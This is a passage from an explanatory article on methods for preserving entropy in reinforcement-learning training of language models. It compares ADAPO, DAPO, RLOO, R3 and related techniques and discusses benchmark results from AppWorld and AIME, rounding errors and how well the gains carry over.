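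ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit based on entropy. When entropy is below its starting level, ADAPO raises the limit in steps of 5%, up to $\epsilon = 0.32$, and when entropy is above that level, it lowers the limit to no less than 0.2.

The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 90 tasks and tested them on 168 normal and 417 harder tasks. The table gives averages over three runs. RLOO is a strictly on-policy method that uses each batch for one update and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

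| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 32B, normal | 32B, harder | Entropy change, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with adjustable bonus | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| GSPO | 56% | 32% | 69% | 51% | −14% |
| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% | −36% |

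REPO-R and ADAPO both improved on the methods they modify, but REPO-R did little better than the adjustable bonus. The standard deviation between runs was as high as six points, so many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. ADAPO failed to hold entropy at its starting level with the larger model, probably because it can't lower the upper limit below 0.2.

Petrenko and colleagues highlight scores of 79% on AppWorld's normal tasks and 71% on its harder ones, which they achieved using RLOO without any added entropy control. These were the best scores reported on AppWorld when they submitted the paper, but they are also the best of three runs, which averaged 77% and 61%. Entropy fell by more than a third in these runs, yet RLOO still had the highest average on the harder tasks. Its drawback is that it is slow, because the model can't write new answers until it has been updated.

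Better evidence for preserving entropy comes from training a model on a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition maths and then on AppWorld, and in the reverse order. Models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO-R still had enough entropy to explore. A developer who plans several rounds of training may therefore benefit from preserving entropy even if it helps little in the first round.

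### Rounding errors

Part of the collapse in these experiments came from rounding errors. Common training programs round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. For a token with a probability of 1%, neighbouring log-probabilities in this format are 1/32 apart, so the calculated ratio can be off by about 3%. A true ratio of 1.18 can appear to exceed the limit of 1.2.

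Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, the reverse of what DAPO is designed to do. Rounding changed the result of clipping for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when they removed it and trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, the 8-billion-parameter model's entropy under DAPO rose quickly instead of collapsing. Some of the collapses other researchers reported may have had the same cause.

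They also prove that rounding makes the ratio look too high on average. But for a token with 1% probability, their formula gives an average error of only about 0.01%, so the experiment is more convincing than the proof. Rounding the ratio can't explain why RLOO lost entropy, since RLOO doesn't use clipping.

### Rewarding unusual answers

A developer can reward the model directly for varied answers. Outcome-based exploration, a method from 2025, gives a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely given to the same problem. If the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times an answer has appeared, an answer on its hundredth appearance gets a tenth of the bonus a new answer gets. This resembles the uncertainty bonus in hiring.

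Counting final answers is practical because a maths problem has far fewer plausible answers than ways to write a solution. But the bonus also rewards new wrong answers, and it counts two methods that reach the same number as one answer.

In another 2025 method, He and colleagues give more weight to right answers to which the model assigns low probability. In the example with A and B, the model writes B a third as often as A, so B needs about three times the weight to be reinforced as much. This method avoids rewarding mistakes, but it works only if the model still writes B occasionally.

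Some objectives score a set of answers together. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, training for pass@k maximises $1-(1-p)^k$, so it weights each problem by the slope of that expression, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. MaxRL, a related method that Huang and colleagues analyse, maximises $\ln p$, so its weight is $1/p$.

| Success rate | Ordinary weight | Pass@8 weight | MaxRL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
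| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | Almost 0 | 1.1 |

Both objectives shift effort towards hard problems, and pass@8 almost stops training on problems that the model usually solves. This can prevent needless narrowing. However, Huang and colleagues point out that, on any one problem, MaxRL pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training. The same is true of pass@k with right-or-wrong rewards, so neither objective favours B over A.

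### Choosing problems and replaying successes

DAPO drops groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, since they give no training signal. Verma recommends choosing problems that the model solves 20–80% of the time. At either end of that range, 83% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. A curriculum applies the same idea throughout training by introducing harder problems as the model improves.

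Dropping a hard problem from training also discards any correct answers the model gave to it earlier. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps past answers in a buffer. If all the new answers to a problem are wrong, it adds earlier correct ones to the group, and if all are correct, it adds earlier wrong ones. For example, adding one stored success to eight failures gives the success an advantage of 2.83 and each failure −0.35, before R3 adjusts for the age of stored answers.

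When the model keeps failing a problem, R3 also puts an earlier wrong answer in the prompt and asks the model to learn from it. It gives partial rewards to answers cut off by the length limit, ranking them higher if the model was very uncertain at a few points but fairly confident overall. The ranking isn't based on whether the reasoning was right, so it could reward answers that merely look like good ones.

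Jiang and colleagues tested R3 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME competition from 28.1% to 47.5%. The model reached only 35.6% without replay, 36.9% without the ranking, and 41.3% without the earlier wrong answers. But JustRL, a deliberately simple training recipe, scored 53.5% in the same comparison. R3 had the advantage of answers about 18% shorter, but the result shows that a simple method can score higher than one with several exploration devices.

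### Problems the model never solves

Replay can't help if the buffer contains no successful attempts. In that case, a developer can give the model a hint, such as the first part of a known solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, but once in eight if the prompt contains the first seven steps. Training can then reinforce the last three steps, and later prompts can include fewer steps.

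A stronger model can also supply demonstrations. The weaker model can copy the stronger model's answers, or it can write its own answers and have the stronger model score each token, which is called on-policy distillation. Huang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation gives less noisy updates when the two models are already similar, but can give much noisier ones when they are very different. This suggests starting with copied answers on problems the weaker model can't solve at all.

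Preserving entropy doesn't ensure that a model learns, as Verma found when training a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. With ordinary GRPO, the agent's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the agent ended up writing answers of about four tokens. A later version, with several changes including Clip-Cov and a KL penalty, stayed stable for 146 steps but didn't learn. Verma attributes this to tasks that were too hard for the model and recommends demonstrations or easier tasks in such cases.

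Raising the sampling temperature is simpler but less selective. Sampling divides every logit by the temperature before picking a token. At a temperature of 2, the example model would give A, B and C probabilities of 46%, 27% and 27%. It would try B more often, but its mistakes would increase by the same amount.

### How well the gains carry over

Chen and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions on two Qwen2.5 models, one of them specialised in maths. The table shows the change from ordinary GRPO in percentage points, averaged over six sets of maths problems.

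| Method | Maths model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Clip-Higher | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Clip-Cov | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| GSPO | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| SAPO (gradual limits in place of clipping) | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Raise entropy, then lower it | +4.7 | +0.8 |
| Let entropy rise and fall within a shrinking range | +3.7 | +1.7 |

Of the established methods, only Clip-Higher improved the average for both models. Chen and colleagues designed the schedules in the last two rows, so they had more reason to tune those well. Gains in maths didn't always extend to other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 37.2%, while the entropy bonus, Clip-Cov, GSPO and SAPO scored between 26.5% and 30.9%. All four did better than GRPO on programming problems.

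The ranking of methods can even reverse with a different starting model. Petrenko and colleagues found that on AppWorld, GRPO-style training collapsed quickly with Qwen3, while RLOO mostly didn't. With the older Qwen2.5, RLOO collapsed and a close variant of GRPO scored slightly higher. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 51% with GRPO, 49% with REPO-R, 46% with ADAPO and 43% with DAPO, which had increased the model's entropy about sixfold. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for this kind of test, which would leave little to gain from exploration.

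Gains at pass@k are less impressive than those at pass@1. R3 raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 19 points and pass@16 by about 7. On Minerva, another maths set, it raised pass@1 from 26.0% to 34.2% but left pass@16 at 55.9%. For Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, skipping outlier tokens raised pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 50% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues did find better pass@32 halfway through training, when pass@1 was about the same for all methods.

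The results for Verma's search agent show how unreliable small tests can be. Its best version scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, with a standard error of about eight points. Later tests with 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between those two scores, so something in the testing procedure probably changed as well.

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the starting models and training conditions differ. Ordinary GRPO scored 17% on AIME 2024 in Wang and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, 24% with Chen and colleagues' maths model, and 45% with Petrenko and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. These gaps are much larger than most of the gains from preserving entropy. None of the models in these tests had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies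 train.
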